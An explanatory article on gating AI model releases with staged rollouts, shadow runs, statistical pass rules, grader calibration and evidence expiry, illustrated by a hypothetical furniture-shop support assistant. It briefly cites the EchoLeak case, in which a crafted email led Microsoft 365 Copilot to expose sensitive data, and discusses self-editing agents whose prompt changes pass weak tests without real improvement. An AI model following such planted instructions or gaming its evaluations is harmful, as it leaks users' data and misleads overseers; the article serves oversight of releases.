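# Gating AI model releases on current evaluation evidence: staged rollout, expiry, re-evaluation after changes, and rollback

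## How a gated release works

A gated release puts a new version of an AI system into use in steps. The developer tests the version privately, then lets a few users try it, and releases it to everyone only if the results so far are good enough. A gate is the rule that the version must meet before each step. If the required results are bad, missing or out of date, the old version stays in use.

Software engineers have used gated releases for years, but applying them to AI is newer. Most of the detailed designs published so far are proposals that have been tried on invented examples or in simulation, but not in a company's real releases.

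### What a test result belongs to

Customers never meet a bare model. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, calls the thing they do meet a configured system: the model plus its prompts, its tools and permissions, its memory and data, the safeguards around it and the setting in which it all runs, serving software included. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, gives the idea a compact form. A configuration is a tuple

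c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e)

where k is the code, d a snapshot of the data, f the definitions that turn raw data into model inputs, θ the model's weights, p the prompts and the logic that strings model calls together, and e the environment in which everything executes. The system's behaviour is B(c), a function of the whole tuple. Change any one entry and, strictly speaking, nobody has tested the result.

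Even a prompt edit can justify re-evaluation. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports experiments in which additions to the prompt alone moved three behaviours in different directions: sticking to a strict data format, citing retrieved documents correctly, and following instructions. Connected data can matter even more. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Testing the model alone could not have found this flaw, because the model has no inbox until it is connected to one.

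A result also needs a date. Alenezi points out that an unchanged configuration can stop meeting its specification because its inputs change. For example, customers may ask different questions in December than in May. A usable evidence record therefore includes the result, the claim it supports, the exact configuration tested, the test date, and an expiry date after which it no longer supports a release.

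### Where staged release came from

Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary release as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, together with an evaluation of it. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried underground because toxic gas overcame the birds first. Jez Humble and Dave Farley described the practice in their book *Continuous Delivery*, and *Canary Release* (2014), an entry on Martin Fowler's software site, notes that companies were doing it before the name caught on. Facebook's first canary was visible only to its own employees. The company IMVU pioneered automatic withdrawal, in which its system restored the old version if business measures fell by a statistically significant amount.

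A staged rollout limits how many requests a defective version can affect. In Google's worked example, a version that fails 20% of the requests it handles causes an overall error rate of 20% if it is released to everyone, but only 1% if it receives 5% of traffic. An overall error rate of 1% can look like ordinary noise, so engineers have to chart the old and new versions separately to see the defect.

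Online experiments, or A/B tests, use the same machinery as canary releases to split users between variants, and Google treats canarying as effectively a kind of A/B test. *Canary Release* recommends keeping the two separate, because a canary is meant to detect breakage and should finish in minutes or hours, while an experiment tests a hypothesis and may need days of data. An AI canary is also meant to detect damage, but it needs to run for about as long as an experiment.

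This is because a bad answer raises no error signal. Google chooses response codes and response time as the best measures for its example service, because a web page that fails or loads slowly is clearly a problem for the user. But a chatbot can invent a returns policy and still respond quickly, and the server will log a success. A person or another model has to read the answer and judge it. A person is slow, while a model is fast but sometimes wrong in the same way. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with ordinary predictive models in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*. They can check incoming data immediately, but they can compare the accuracy of two versions only on cases where the correct answers have arrived. They also note that canary releases for models, as opposed to software, have had little formal study under changing data.

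### One update, from candidate to withdrawal

A hypothetical online furniture shop has a support assistant that answers questions about delivery and returns, looks up the customer's order, and can refund up to £100 without staff approval. Version 14 is in use, which makes it the incumbent. The team has built version 15, which uses a newer model and a rewritten prompt.

The team first freezes version 15, recording the model, prompt, tools, document store and settings under one identifier. Nobody changes them after that. If the team cannot say exactly what is in the candidate, there is nothing to test and the process stops. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) requires every modified candidate to get a new identity and earn a new verdict. If the team fixes one line of the prompt after a failed test, the result is version 16, which starts with no passed tests. The shop also writes down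 its pass rule before anyone has seen a score. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) would also have the shop set the risk tier at this point, since the tier determines how wide the canary may be, who must approve it and who can order a rollback. Refunds move money, so the shop puts version 15 in its top tier.

Next, the team tests version 15 offline on stored cases, with no customers involved. It runs version 14, the current version, on the same cases, because a score of 91% means little without a comparison. Some failures can't be offset by improvements elsewhere. For example, better answers about sofas don't make up for version 15 being able to look up another customer's order. Lonkar distinguishes three outcomes: the candidate passes, it fails, or the evidence is inconclusive. The current version stays in place after either a failure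 or an inconclusive result, but the log should record the two separately because they call for different follow-up work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats a crashed test server as a separate case, which can block the release but doesn't count against the candidate.

A test with no failures can prove less than it seems to. In Srivastava's own invented example, also about a refund agent, testers try to force 25 over-limit refunds through the system and none goes through. Zero failures in 25 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 13.7%, which is above the 10% threshold fixed beforehand, so the claim stays unresolved. A reviewer outside the building team later makes 60 forced attempts against a newly added server-side check, again without a failure, which lowers the bound to 6%.

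If version 15 passes and the shop's named approver signs off the next step, it goes into a shadow run. Each live request goes to both versions. Version 14 answers the customer, and version 15's answer goes into a file for the judges. AWS's *Continuous deployment* lists this as a standard way to promote machine-learning models, and *Canarying Releases* describes nearly the same method, called traffic teeing. *PEAR* (2026) uses it in an industrial search system, where changes that do well on replayed historical requests move on to copies of live ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends first recording the outputs without acting on them, then starting a limited rollout with stopping criteria set in advance.

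In one experiment, shadow running revealed 40% of the regressions that sandbox tests alone had missed. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, upgraded the skills of a simulated robot arm over six rounds, with 15 random seeds. By the last round, unsafe activations had reached 60% with immediate replacement, against none under the staged process, though the staged process had a lower task success rate (67.4% against 72.9%). Because these results come from simulated robot manipulation, the 40% figure should not be applied to a support desk, but most of the designs offer no measurements at all.

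Shadow runs also have limitations. The shop must replace the refund tool with a dummy that only logs the call, or customers will get two refunds. A customer's second message responds to what version 14 said, so the shadow run can't show how a conversation would develop with version 15. If the judges have not reviewed enough of the recorded answers, the shop keeps version 15 in the shadow run, which uses computing time but doesn't affect customers.

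Only a canary shows what happens when real people react to the new version. Thoughtworks' *1% canary* argues for 1% of users. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, and *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives 10% as an example, with automatic rollback if the measures worsen. These look like rules of thumb. Lonkar lists other ways to limit a canary besides traffic, such as which tools it may use, how many calls it may make and which data it may read. For agents that alter records, Lonkar suggests keeping them in shadow or requiring human approval of each action. So the shop sends 5% of conversations to version 15 for a month, and a member of staff approves every refund. The shop also names a condition that ends the canary and a person on duty with the authority to end it.

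At 40,000 conversations a month, the canary handles 2,000. If version 15 reveals someone else's address once in every 10,000 conversations, there is about an 82% chance that the canary contains no such case, yet the shop should expect around four a month after full release. By Srivastava's figures, it takes 299 clean trials to bound a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and 2,995 to bound it below 0.1%. Two thousand clean conversations would be too few to establish the 0.1% bound even if the judges caught every failure, and they will miss some.

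There is also some evidence against canaries. Sadeghian and colleagues compared update policies for predictive models on 13 data streams. When retraining counted no more against the score than a single prediction error, removing the canary, and rollback with it, gave better overall results on 11 of the 13. But their score treats all errors as equally bad, so preventing a disaster improves it no more than preventing a minor mistake. The finding applies most to models whose retraining is frequent and takes few resources and whose mistakes are small, and less to an assistant that handles money and addresses.

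At the end of the month, the shop's head of customer service, who did not build version 15, compares the results with the criteria written at the start. If the results meet the criteria, version 15 becomes the default for all traffic. If the judges have read only a third of the sampled conversations, version 15 either stays at 5% of traffic until its approval expires or is rolled back. A lack of complaints can't replace the missing reviews. Under Srivastava's rules, if nobody monitors something, a lack of reported problems leaves the question unresolved. The rules also require every approval to have a name, a date and an expiry, and an expired approval is treated as no approval.

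Three weeks later the shop adds a page about Christmas gift returns to its document store. Version 15 treats the page as covering all orders and starts refunding purchases that are months too old. The shop finds the error in a weekly sample, and the duty manager performs a rollback by restoring version 14. (AWS distinguishes this from a fallback, in which a simple fixed rule replaces the model.) But version 14 was never tested with the new page either, so the shop must also take the page down to return to a configuration it has tested.

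Rolling back the assistant does not recover the refunds. Lonkar stresses that restoring a configuration does not reverse the system's external actions, and recommends that operators identify the irreversible ones before switching a candidate on. The shop can still use the failure to test later versions, following the process in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026). Experts remove personal data from the incident and turn it into a reproducible test, which later versions must pass and nobody may drop just to get a release through. The repaired assistant starts the release process from the beginning as a new candidate.

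### Quality gates and severe-risk gates

So far the worst outcome has been some lost money and a leaked address. Developers also use gates for much more serious harms, especially the possibility that a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They still freeze a version, make a claim about it, choose a threshold before the test, and refuse to advance the release if evidence is missing. The differences are in what counts as evidence and who makes the decision.

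Ordinary use provides the best evidence of quality, and a small canary is a sensible way to collect it. A canary is nearly useless for assessing severe misuse, because two thousand people asking about sofas are unlikely to include an attacker, and a single successful attack could be enough to cause serious harm. Specialists therefore have to test for severe misuse before outside users have access, first by trying to draw the dangerous ability out of the model and then by trying to break the safeguards around it. Srivastava adds that expected harm from misuse depends on how often people attempt it as well as how often they succeed, and that the attempt rate changes with the system and its controls. A test result therefore holds only for the effort the testers put in, and a more determined attacker may do better.

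This is also why, under his rules, limiting a release to a small share of traffic does not count as a safeguard against high-consequence harm, which he defines as severe or irreversible. Releasing a model to five percent of users limits how often a harm can happen but does not prevent it. If a claim about such harm is unresolved, the operator needs a control outside the model that blocks the harm from reaching people, and test results showing that the control works, before running even a limited pilot.

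A product owner can reasonably decide a quality gate, and may accept slightly slower replies in exchange for better ones. For high-consequence decisions, Srivastava requires an approver who is neither the business owner nor one of the people who ran the evaluation, and evidence that does not come only from the team that built the system. Srivastava also does not allow commercial benefits to override an outright prohibition. In practice, company policies and laws determine who the approver is.

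The two gates often belong to different organisations. The furniture shop can judge whether version 15 explains the returns policy correctly, but it cannot determine whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack, so it relies on the model's developer for that. The developer tested its own configuration, with its own safeguards and tools. If the shop later gives the assistant a tool that runs code, the developer's result no longer applies to the shop's system.

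## How a gate decides whether a candidate may advance

The simplest pass rule releases a candidate if it scores higher than the incumbent on a set of test cases. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes this as the near-universal rule among agents that edit their own prompts. Suppose the furniture shop used it, and version 15 got 912 of 1,000 test questions right against 910 for version 14. The rule would release version 15, although a second run of the same test could easily reverse the order. The rule also doesn't account for anything the score leaves out, so it could release version 15 for answering more questions about sofas even if it passes fewer angry customers to a human.

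Researchers published several stricter rules in 2026, and two groups tried theirs on working language-model agents.

### A gain that matters, and no real loss elsewhere

Lonkar wrote his rule, Evidence-Governed Evolution, for agents that propose changes to themselves, but it works just as well when people write the update. The team draws the test cases only after freezing the candidate, so nobody can have tuned the candidate to them. The candidate and a comparison version answer the same cases. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, and subtracting one version's score from the other's on each case gives a paired difference between −1 and 1. Pairing cancels out much of the effect of a question's difficulty, because a hard question is hard for both versions.

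The average difference is only an estimate, so the rule uses a lower confidence bound, L. The true average can fall below L only with a small probability, which the team chooses in advance. The candidate passes if

- L ≥ δ on at least one primary measure,
- L ≥ −ε on every protected measure, and
- it passes every mandatory check.

Here δ is the smallest gain worth having and ε is the non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss. The team fixes both before testing. The shop might choose correct answers as its primary measure, with δ = 0.03. It might protect two other measures, following the returns policy and handing difficult cases to staff, with ε = 0.02 for each. If version 15 then showed an average gain of 0.04 with a lower bound of 0.01, it would not pass, because the true gain could still be below 0.03.

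Lonkar compares the candidate with the incumbent on the primary measures, since an update ought to beat what customers already have. He compares it with a fixed older version on the protected measures, so that small losses can't build up from one release to the next.

Mandatory checks cover things like tool permissions, data access, spending limits and required approvals. Lonkar advises against relying on a learned classifier alone where a violation would be unacceptable. So the shop should make the order system refuse any request from version 15 to open a stranger's order, and then test the refusal, rather than use a model to predict whether version 15 would open one.

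### Why test cases wear out

Suppose the shop tries forty prompts on the same 200 questions, and none is really better than version 14's prompt. Their scores will still vary by luck, and the highest will probably beat version 14's because that prompt happens to suit those 200 questions. If the team also reads the failures and rewrites the prompt to fix them, it is using the test questions to design the prompt.

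ZayxShawn tested a simple acceptance rule on small Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mostly using school maths problems. In each round, a second model proposed one prompt edit, and the rule kept the edit if it raised the score on a fixed set of 40 problems. ZayxShawn checked whether the edits really helped on 120 separate problems that the rule never used. When the models' answers varied randomly and there was no real gain to find, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of those edits brought no improvement on the separate problems, and the weakest model ended 4.9 points worse than it started.

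Lonkar proposes dividing the cases into three sets. Developers may use one set freely and another to compare designs, but the audit set stays closed until the candidate, the measures and the margins are final. If the team changes the candidate because of an audit result, the new candidate needs new audit cases. Labelling a file "test set" is not enough, because developers can learn about the cases without opening the file. If someone tells them that version 15 did badly on returns, and they fix returns, those cases are no longer fresh.

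How the team chose the test cases matters too. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict what short computer programs print. The test had 889 programs, chosen because the untrained model had failed them. After one round of training, four separately trained copies went from 12 right answers to between 92 and 131. On a new test of 2,340 programs, the same round moved the average from 8.3% to 8.7%, which Schröder could not distinguish from no change. After that first round, the copies got some programs right that the untrained model had missed, but they failed many that it had gotten right, and the original test contained almost none of those. Later rounds did bring real gains on the new test, with scores of up to 16.7%.

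A support team could easily bias a comparison toward the candidate by building its test set from past complaints. The incumbent scores near zero on such a set because the set consists of its failures, so almost any different version looks like an improvement. Old incidents make good pass-or-fail checks, but the team should measure improvement on ordinary conversations.

Because fresh cases are expensive, some designs try to use fewer. ZayxShawn's own gate works like a bet with a starting stake of 1. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 each time only the candidate gets a case right and by 0.5 each time only the incumbent does. Cases that both get right or both get wrong are skipped. The candidate passes if the stake reaches 20, which requires at least eight cases that only the candidate gets right. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however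 often the team checks the stake. In a trial with one real improvement hidden among useless edits, this gate accepted only the real improvement in every run, while 30–42% of the edits that the simple rule accepted were useless or harmful. But the trial had only five runs per model, and the 5% limit does not formally hold when cases are reused to design the next candidate.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, also reuse cases, but require stronger evidence when a case has probably appeared before. They compared five gates on agents built from two language models, over 30 rounds of proposed changes, on two sets of reading questions and one of programming problems. On average, 45.59% of the updates that the simple rule accepted brought no improvement on held-out cases, compared with 2.78% for their gate, TRUST. Gates could also be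 too strict. Of the two designed to avoid even one bad acceptance in the whole run, one accepted nothing and the other accepted three updates across all the experiments. TRUST accepted only about 11–21% of the updates that would have helped.

Agents under the simple rule improved by an average of 23.6 points across the six settings, close to the 24.8 points under TRUST, because the good updates outweighed the bad. But their worst drop from an earlier peak averaged about 5 points, compared with 0.05 under TRUST. The average improvement may matter most in a laboratory, but such drops affect a shop's customers, who have to use whichever version is live that week.

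The guarantees also differ. Lonkar limits the chance of accepting any bad candidate over the whole series of tests. ZayxShawn limits it separately for each candidate, so if twenty worthless candidates each had an independent 5% chance of being accepted, the chance of accepting at least one would be 64%. Gao and colleagues limit the expected share of accepted updates that lose more than a set tolerance, and in their experiments they allowed a share of 30% and a tolerance of 10 points. That may suit an agent that can try again an hour later. Lonkar's guarantee is the appropriate one for a shop that makes a few releases a year and lets its assistant spend money, but it needs by far the most test cases.

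### Checking the grader

The grader is usually another model, and it can be biased. If it gives higher scores to long, polite answers and version 15 writes more of them, version 15's score will rise even if its answers are no more useful.

Lonkar corrects for this by running a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of human reviewers or a program that can verify the answer, on a separate sample of cases. For each case the team takes the automatic grader's paired difference and subtracts the trusted procedure's. The average of these figures estimates how far the grader favours the candidate. The gate then subtracts a cautious estimate of that bias from the candidate's result:

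L = d̄ − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − w̄ − √(8 ln(1/c)/m)

Here d̄ is the average difference the automatic grader measures on n test cases, and w̄ is the grader's average bias on m calibration cases. The two square roots allow for sampling error, with e and c as the accepted chances of being wrong. The team has to repeat the calibration for every candidate, because a new version may write in a style that the grader scores differently.

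Lonkar tested the calibrated gate only in simulation, using 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates each, some with a true gain of 0.25 and some with a true loss of 0.10. When the grader overrated candidates by 0.25, a gate without calibration accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns, while the calibrated gate accepted no harmful ones. With 5,000 cases in each sample, the calibrated gate also rejected between a quarter and a half of the good candidates, but this problem disappeared at 20,000 cases.

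The correction fails if the calibration cases are unlike the test cases. In another simulation, the grader's bias was 0.25 on the test cases but 0.05 on the calibration cases, and the calibrated gate accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns. A shop could create this mismatch by calibrating on short delivery questions and testing on long arguments about refunds.

There is better evidence that graders themselves can be poor. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe a gate that an Italian IT consultancy uses for assistants that answer from a client's documents. Since the clients' data is confidential, they tested two grading models on 1,200 public examples, asking whether each answer stuck to its documents. They report the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen faithful answer above an unfaithful one, where 50% is guessing. The cheaper model,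 gpt-4.1-nano, managed 60%, and gpt-4o managed 78%. The cheap grader returned perfectly formatted scores with plausible explanations throughout, so nobody could have spotted the problem by looking at its output. Even gpt-4o ranged from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on expert questions. (The reference labels came from models that the benchmark's makers had calibrated against human judgements, so they contain some errors too.)

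Zeloni and colleagues therefore require a new check of the grader for each client. Two people independently label at least 100 examples, including borderline ones. Until the results are good enough, the grader can send a release to human review but cannot block it. A new grading model or provider also requires a new check. This takes far less work than Lonkar's calibration and is much more likely to happen, but it measures the grader's general reliability and could miss a bias towards a particular candidate.

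### How many cases are enough

Lonkar's bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result that limits how far an average is likely to be from the true value, given only the range of the scores. For paired differences between −1 and 1, and a 5% chance of error on one side, the width of the bound is √(2 ln(20)/n). A width of 0.02 requires about 15,000 cases. If version 15 showed an average gain of 0.05 on that many cases, L would be 0.03, just enough to meet the shop's δ.

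On a protected measure with a margin of 0.02, 15,000 cases are enough for a candidate to pass if the observed difference is exactly zero. But a candidate that is as good as the current version will score below it about half the time, and would then fail. The shop needs about 60,000 cases to give such a candidate a 95% chance of passing under the same worst-case assumptions.

The grader's bias can range from −2 to 2, so calibrating it to within 0.02 takes another 60,000 cases, all scored by the expensive procedure. Lonkar also divides the total allowance for error among all measures and candidates, giving later candidates a smaller share. In his planning example, which has three measures and a true effect that clears its threshold by 0.10, the first candidate needs 84,564 cases per measure and the hundredth needs 231,929. If the effect cleared the threshold by only 0.02, the first candidate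 would need about 2.1 million cases per measure.

No furniture shop will test this many cases. The counts are so high because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible variation, but two versions of the same assistant usually agree on most questions. If answers are either right or wrong and two equally good versions differ on one case in ten, the usual normal approximation gives about 680 cases instead of 15,000, and about 2,700 instead of 60,000. Lonkar mentions bounds that take the observed variation into account, but each depends on its own assumptions. The shop would be relying on its versions behaving alike, which is less safe to assume after changing the model than after changing the wording.

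All these figures assume independent cases. A shop learns less from twenty questions from one angry customer than from twenty questions from twenty customers. Schröder's 889 programs came from only 25 templates. If every program is counted as independent, the third round of training appears to have helped all four copies of the model, but after allowing for the templates, the improvement remained in only one or two.

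Average scores are also unsuitable for detecting rare disasters. One leaked address in 10,000 conversations lowers the average by 0.0001, which is too small for any margin to detect. The shop has to count these failures instead, and usually hopes to find none. If the true failure rate is u, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is the value of u at which that chance is 2.5%, so u = 1 − 0.025^(1/n). This gives 0.137 for 25 clean trials and 0.060 for 60, as in the earlier refund example.

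The team also has to choose the kind of interval in advance. A one-sided 95% limit puts the chance at 5% instead, and 60 clean trials give an upper limit of 4.9%. With a threshold of 5%, the same 60 trials would pass under a one-sided limit but fail under a two-sided one.

For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 requests, a canary must handle about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. At 2,000 conversations a month, the shop's canary would take twelve and a half years to reach that number.

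### Passing, failing and waiting for more evidence

With so few cases, many candidates will neither clearly pass nor clearly fail. *Statistical Software Engineering with Tuned Variables* (Busany, 2026) gives an invented example of a support assistant that scores 0.840 on 500 customer tickets. Its replacement must improve quality by at least 0.010 and keep its rate of biased answers within 0.05.

| Candidate | Estimated gain in quality (interval) | Safety evidence | Decision |
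|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 (0.012 to 0.028) | Bias rate between 0.038 and 0.062 | Fail |
| 2 | 0.005 (−0.003 to 0.013) | Safe | Defer |
| 3 | 0.018 (0.011 to 0.025) | Within limits; cost and speed acceptable | Pass |

Candidate 1 has the largest gain but fails under Busany's rule because its bias rate might be 0.038, which is allowed, or 0.062, which is not. That rule fails a candidate when its safety is in doubt, but only delays it when its quality is in doubt. Under Lonkar's rule, the result would be inconclusive because nobody has shown that candidate 1 breaks the limit. Developers would try to reduce the bias after a failure, but after an inconclusive result they might just test more tickets. Lonkar's label is more accurate here, but Busany's keeps people from mistaking a possible safety problem for a paperwork delay.

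The example also makes 500 tickets look more informative than they are. If each answer is either right or wrong, a gain of 0.018 means nine more right answers. Even if candidate 3 got every ticket right that the incumbent did, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.006 to 0.030. That includes gains below 0.010, so candidate 3 would have to wait too. Getting intervals as narrow as Busany's would require partial marks or more tickets.

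Waiting tempts teams to keep testing another hundred tickets and rechecking the results until the candidate passes. Lonkar allows extra cases only if the team planned for them in advance or uses a method that permits repeated checks, such as ZayxShawn's betting test.

The AGO gate has four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. To compare two versions, it estimates the probability that the candidate's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the incumbent's. Under the stricter of its two settings, it sends the candidate to manual review at a probability of 40% and blocks it at 80%. Zeloni and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons at each of five test sizes. The incumbent passed 86.5% of cases on average, and the candidate was five points worse, the same, or five points better. They compared the gate with a simple rule that promotes any candidate whose observed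 score is no more than three points below the incumbent's.

| Test cases | Worse version promoted: simple rule | Worse version promoted: AGO | Unchanged version held back: simple rule | Unchanged version held back: AGO | Better version promoted: AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 40.3% | 48.6% | 71.5% |
| 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 43.7% | 47.3% | 78.9% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 39.3% | 85.1% |
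| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 23.4% | 30.0% | 95.9% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 17.9% | 23.8% | 99.4% |

Even with 200 cases, AGO promoted more than a fifth of the candidates that were five points worse. Compared with the simple rule at that size, it stopped 71 more bad releases per 1,000 and held back 59 more harmless ones. Much of this difference comes from AGO being stricter. With the review threshold at 50% instead of 40%, it promoted between 29.8% and 43.9% of the worse candidates, about as many as the simple rule. Zeloni and colleagues did not test whether a simple rule with a tighter cut-off might do as well as their statistical model. A team with 50 test cases would gain more from adding cases than from switching gates.

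### When a check has no result

Evidence is sometimes missing because the grader crashed, the logs are incomplete or nobody used the feature. AGO never promotes a candidate on missing evidence. If the grader returns anything other than a valid score, AGO records the check as failed and sends the case to a person. A test case with no results is "not evaluable", and one such case rules out automatic promotion for the whole version.

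The argument for this is that letting unmeasured checks pass would reward teams for not measuring. AGO's rule also protects against every candidate passing because the grading service is down. But this protection depends on every check reporting when it could not run. AGO's formula tests only whether any of the recorded results are failures, so if a case has some results but one check recorded nothing, the formula does not detect the omission. Comparing the recorded results with a list of expected results would reveal it.

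A strict gate can prolong harm when the version already in production is the dangerous one. Suppose version 14 is leaking addresses, version 15 fixes the leak, and the grader is down. A gate that requires complete evidence blocks version 15, so the leak continues. If the gate sends the decision to a person instead, as AGO does, the shop can release the fix or switch off order lookups until the grader is back.

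ICAN-Deploy, a system for updating robots, has the opposite default and promotes a new version of a skill if it receives no traffic during its 30-second canary period. Before that, the version goes through a validator and a shadow replay. The system comes from the research group behind the simulated robot-arm upgrades in the previous section, and is designed to keep a robot's certified identity code the same while its skills change (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026, *ICAN-DEPLOY*).

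There is a practical reason to release a new version even when its canary has received no traffic. A robot may use some skills only once a week, and requiring live use within 30 seconds would leave those skills permanently out of date. The new version has also passed two earlier checks by then. But a canary without traffic has tested nothing. The default is also dangerous if a routing fault keeps requests from reaching the canary, because ICAN-Deploy will still release the new version fully.

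ICAN-Deploy rolled back in all 50 trials in which Qin and colleagues made the monitoring code crash, so a broken monitor stops a release, although an idle one lets it through. It also doesn't count events that are still waiting for a human decision, so that an operator's short break won't look like a fault. But few people will review an incident within 30 seconds, so this rule may exclude the most doubtful events.

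The main ICAN-Deploy experiment ran 100 canaries on a simulated robot arm and found that the identity code never changed. It did not test whether ICAN-Deploy promotes good versions and rejects bad ones. Each canary handled five grasping requests, and five clean attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 52%. Requiring a minimum number of attempts would be better than running each canary for a fixed time. Thirty-six clean grasps would bring the upper limit below 10% and would take less than four minutes at five grasps every half minute.

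## How evidence expires and which changes invalidate it

A release candidate passes its gate based on tests of one configuration over one period. Afterwards the world keeps changing, and the system usually does too, until the result no longer supports the release. Release rules therefore make each evidence record expire on a date the team sets in advance, or sooner if something the record depends on changes.

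An expiry rule needs both a calendar date and a list of changes that invalidate the evidence early. Suppose the furniture shop gives version 15's test results a life of 90 days, and its supplier replaces the model on day 10. Without the list of changes, the results would count for another 80 days, although they describe a model no longer in use. The date limits how long the shop relies on results that have become outdated without any entry in its change log. For example, customers can start asking about a new product range, people who want free refunds can find new ways to trick the assistant, and a supplier can update a hosted model under the same name without telling the shop.

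*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives each profile a validity interval and a machine-readable list of the changes that void it. These changes normally include a move into a new field of operation, a new class of action with worse possible consequences, the removal of a critical control, new access, new routes for agents to delegate work to each other, and any change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour. When agents run on a shared platform, a material change to the platform voids the platform's profile and every agent profile that builds on it.

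A test can go out of date, as can the system it evaluates. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting evaluations, asks evaluators which events would make them reconsider a test. Its examples include contamination, where test questions have got into the training data, and saturation, where nearly every system gets full marks. If the model's developer has trained on the shop's 1,000 questions, rerunning them tomorrow adds little information, even though the result has a more recent date.

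Researchers have given little attention to how long evaluation evidence stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents, published between January 2019 and March 2026, and put 105 under behaviour but only 14 under how validity holds up over time. One person screened the papers and nobody graded their quality, so the counts show where researchers have worked but not how good the work is.

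### The Evidence Validity Register

The most detailed of the published rules is the Evidence Validity Register that Srivastava proposes. Each entry contains:

- the claim, with pointers to the test and its logs
- the exact version of every part of the configured system, including its controls and monitoring
- the operating conditions, the test date, the uncertainty and a named owner
- a review-by date and, optionally, a hard expiry date
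- the events that void the evidence (compulsory for claims about high-consequence harm) and the reassessment they require
- any authorization that depends on the evidence, and the components that the evidence itself depends on

After the review-by date, the claim stands only until a stated retest deadline, and the team can't use it to give the system more authority. After the hard expiry date, the evidence no longer supports any claim.

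For the change clock, the team rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral, and each change as a patch, minor or major. The two ratings together determine what happens to the evidence:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

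A review means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence that needs a retest can support the existing authorization up to a deadline, but it cannot support a new decision until the team reruns the test. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim. Srivastava calls these values illustrative defaults, which an organisation may tighten.

Six rules go with the table:

- **E1.** Only declared dependencies count. If a record declares none, any change larger than a patch sends it for a retest.
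- **E2.** When a claim's evidence becomes invalid, the claim is unresolved again. If the evidence needs a retest, the claim stands until the deadline but can't justify more authority.
- **E3.** When evidence behind an authorization needs a retest or becomes invalid, whoever has authority over that decision must review the authorization. The register doesn't make the decision for them.
- **E4.** An authorization may not expire later than the hard expiry of any evidence it depends on.
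- **E5.** A supported claim about a high-consequence harm needs at least one record in the register, and expired evidence can't support it.
- **E6.** The table does not model many small patches adding up, so each organisation should set its own limit on cumulative change.

Without E4, the shop could approve version 15 for a year based on security tests that are valid for only three months. Srivastava also caps each authorization according to how closely the system needs monitoring, at 90 days for the top tier, 180 for the next and 365 for the other two. An approval ends at its cap or when its evidence expires, whichever comes first, so if the shop's refund tests expire after 60 days, a top-tier approval lasts 60 days. But the hard expiry date is optional, and if a team leaves it blank, only the cap limits how long the approval lasts.

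Good monitoring doesn't extend either date, because an automated check can only show that a measure has crossed a threshold. To find out whether the safeguards still work, the team has to force failures, by default once a month for the top tier.

### One prompt patch and one new model

Srivastava applies the table to the invented refund agent from the earlier sections, which has four evidence records.

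| Evidence record | Dependency on the model | After a prompt patch | After a major model change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The server blocks refunds over the limit | Critical | Stands | Invalid |
| 2. Monitoring drill | Peripheral | Stands | Review |
| 3. The server blocks access to other customers' accounts | Relevant | Stands | Retest |
| 4. Drill timing how fast staff detect a failure | None | Stands | Stands |

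The prompt patch doesn't affect any of the records because none of them lists the prompt as critical. The new model affects three of the four records. Record 1 becomes invalid, so the claim that the server blocks over-limit refunds is unresolved again, and the approver must review the pilot that relied on it. Somebody checks whether record 2 is still valid, and the team reruns the account tests for record 3. A minor model update would have required a retest for record 1 and a review for record 3, and would not have affected the other two.

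Srivastava also invented the dependency ratings, choosing them to reproduce a table already published in the framework. The register exists only as a written design and a demonstration script, and the paper reports no trial on a real system.

Whether evidence stays valid after a change depends heavily on the ratings. The claim behind record 1 is that the server refuses large refunds whatever the model asks for. If that is true, replacing the model shouldn't matter much, and "relevant" looks as reasonable a rating as "critical". With a "relevant" rating, a major model change would lead to a retest, and the claim would stand until the deadline. But a new model might send requests in forms that the tests never tried, so two careful people could disagree about the rating.

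The paper doesn't define a patch either. The page about Christmas returns that misled version 15 was one new document among hundreds, so adding it looks like a patch. The table would have required nothing unless the refund record listed the document store as critical, and then only that somebody look at the record.

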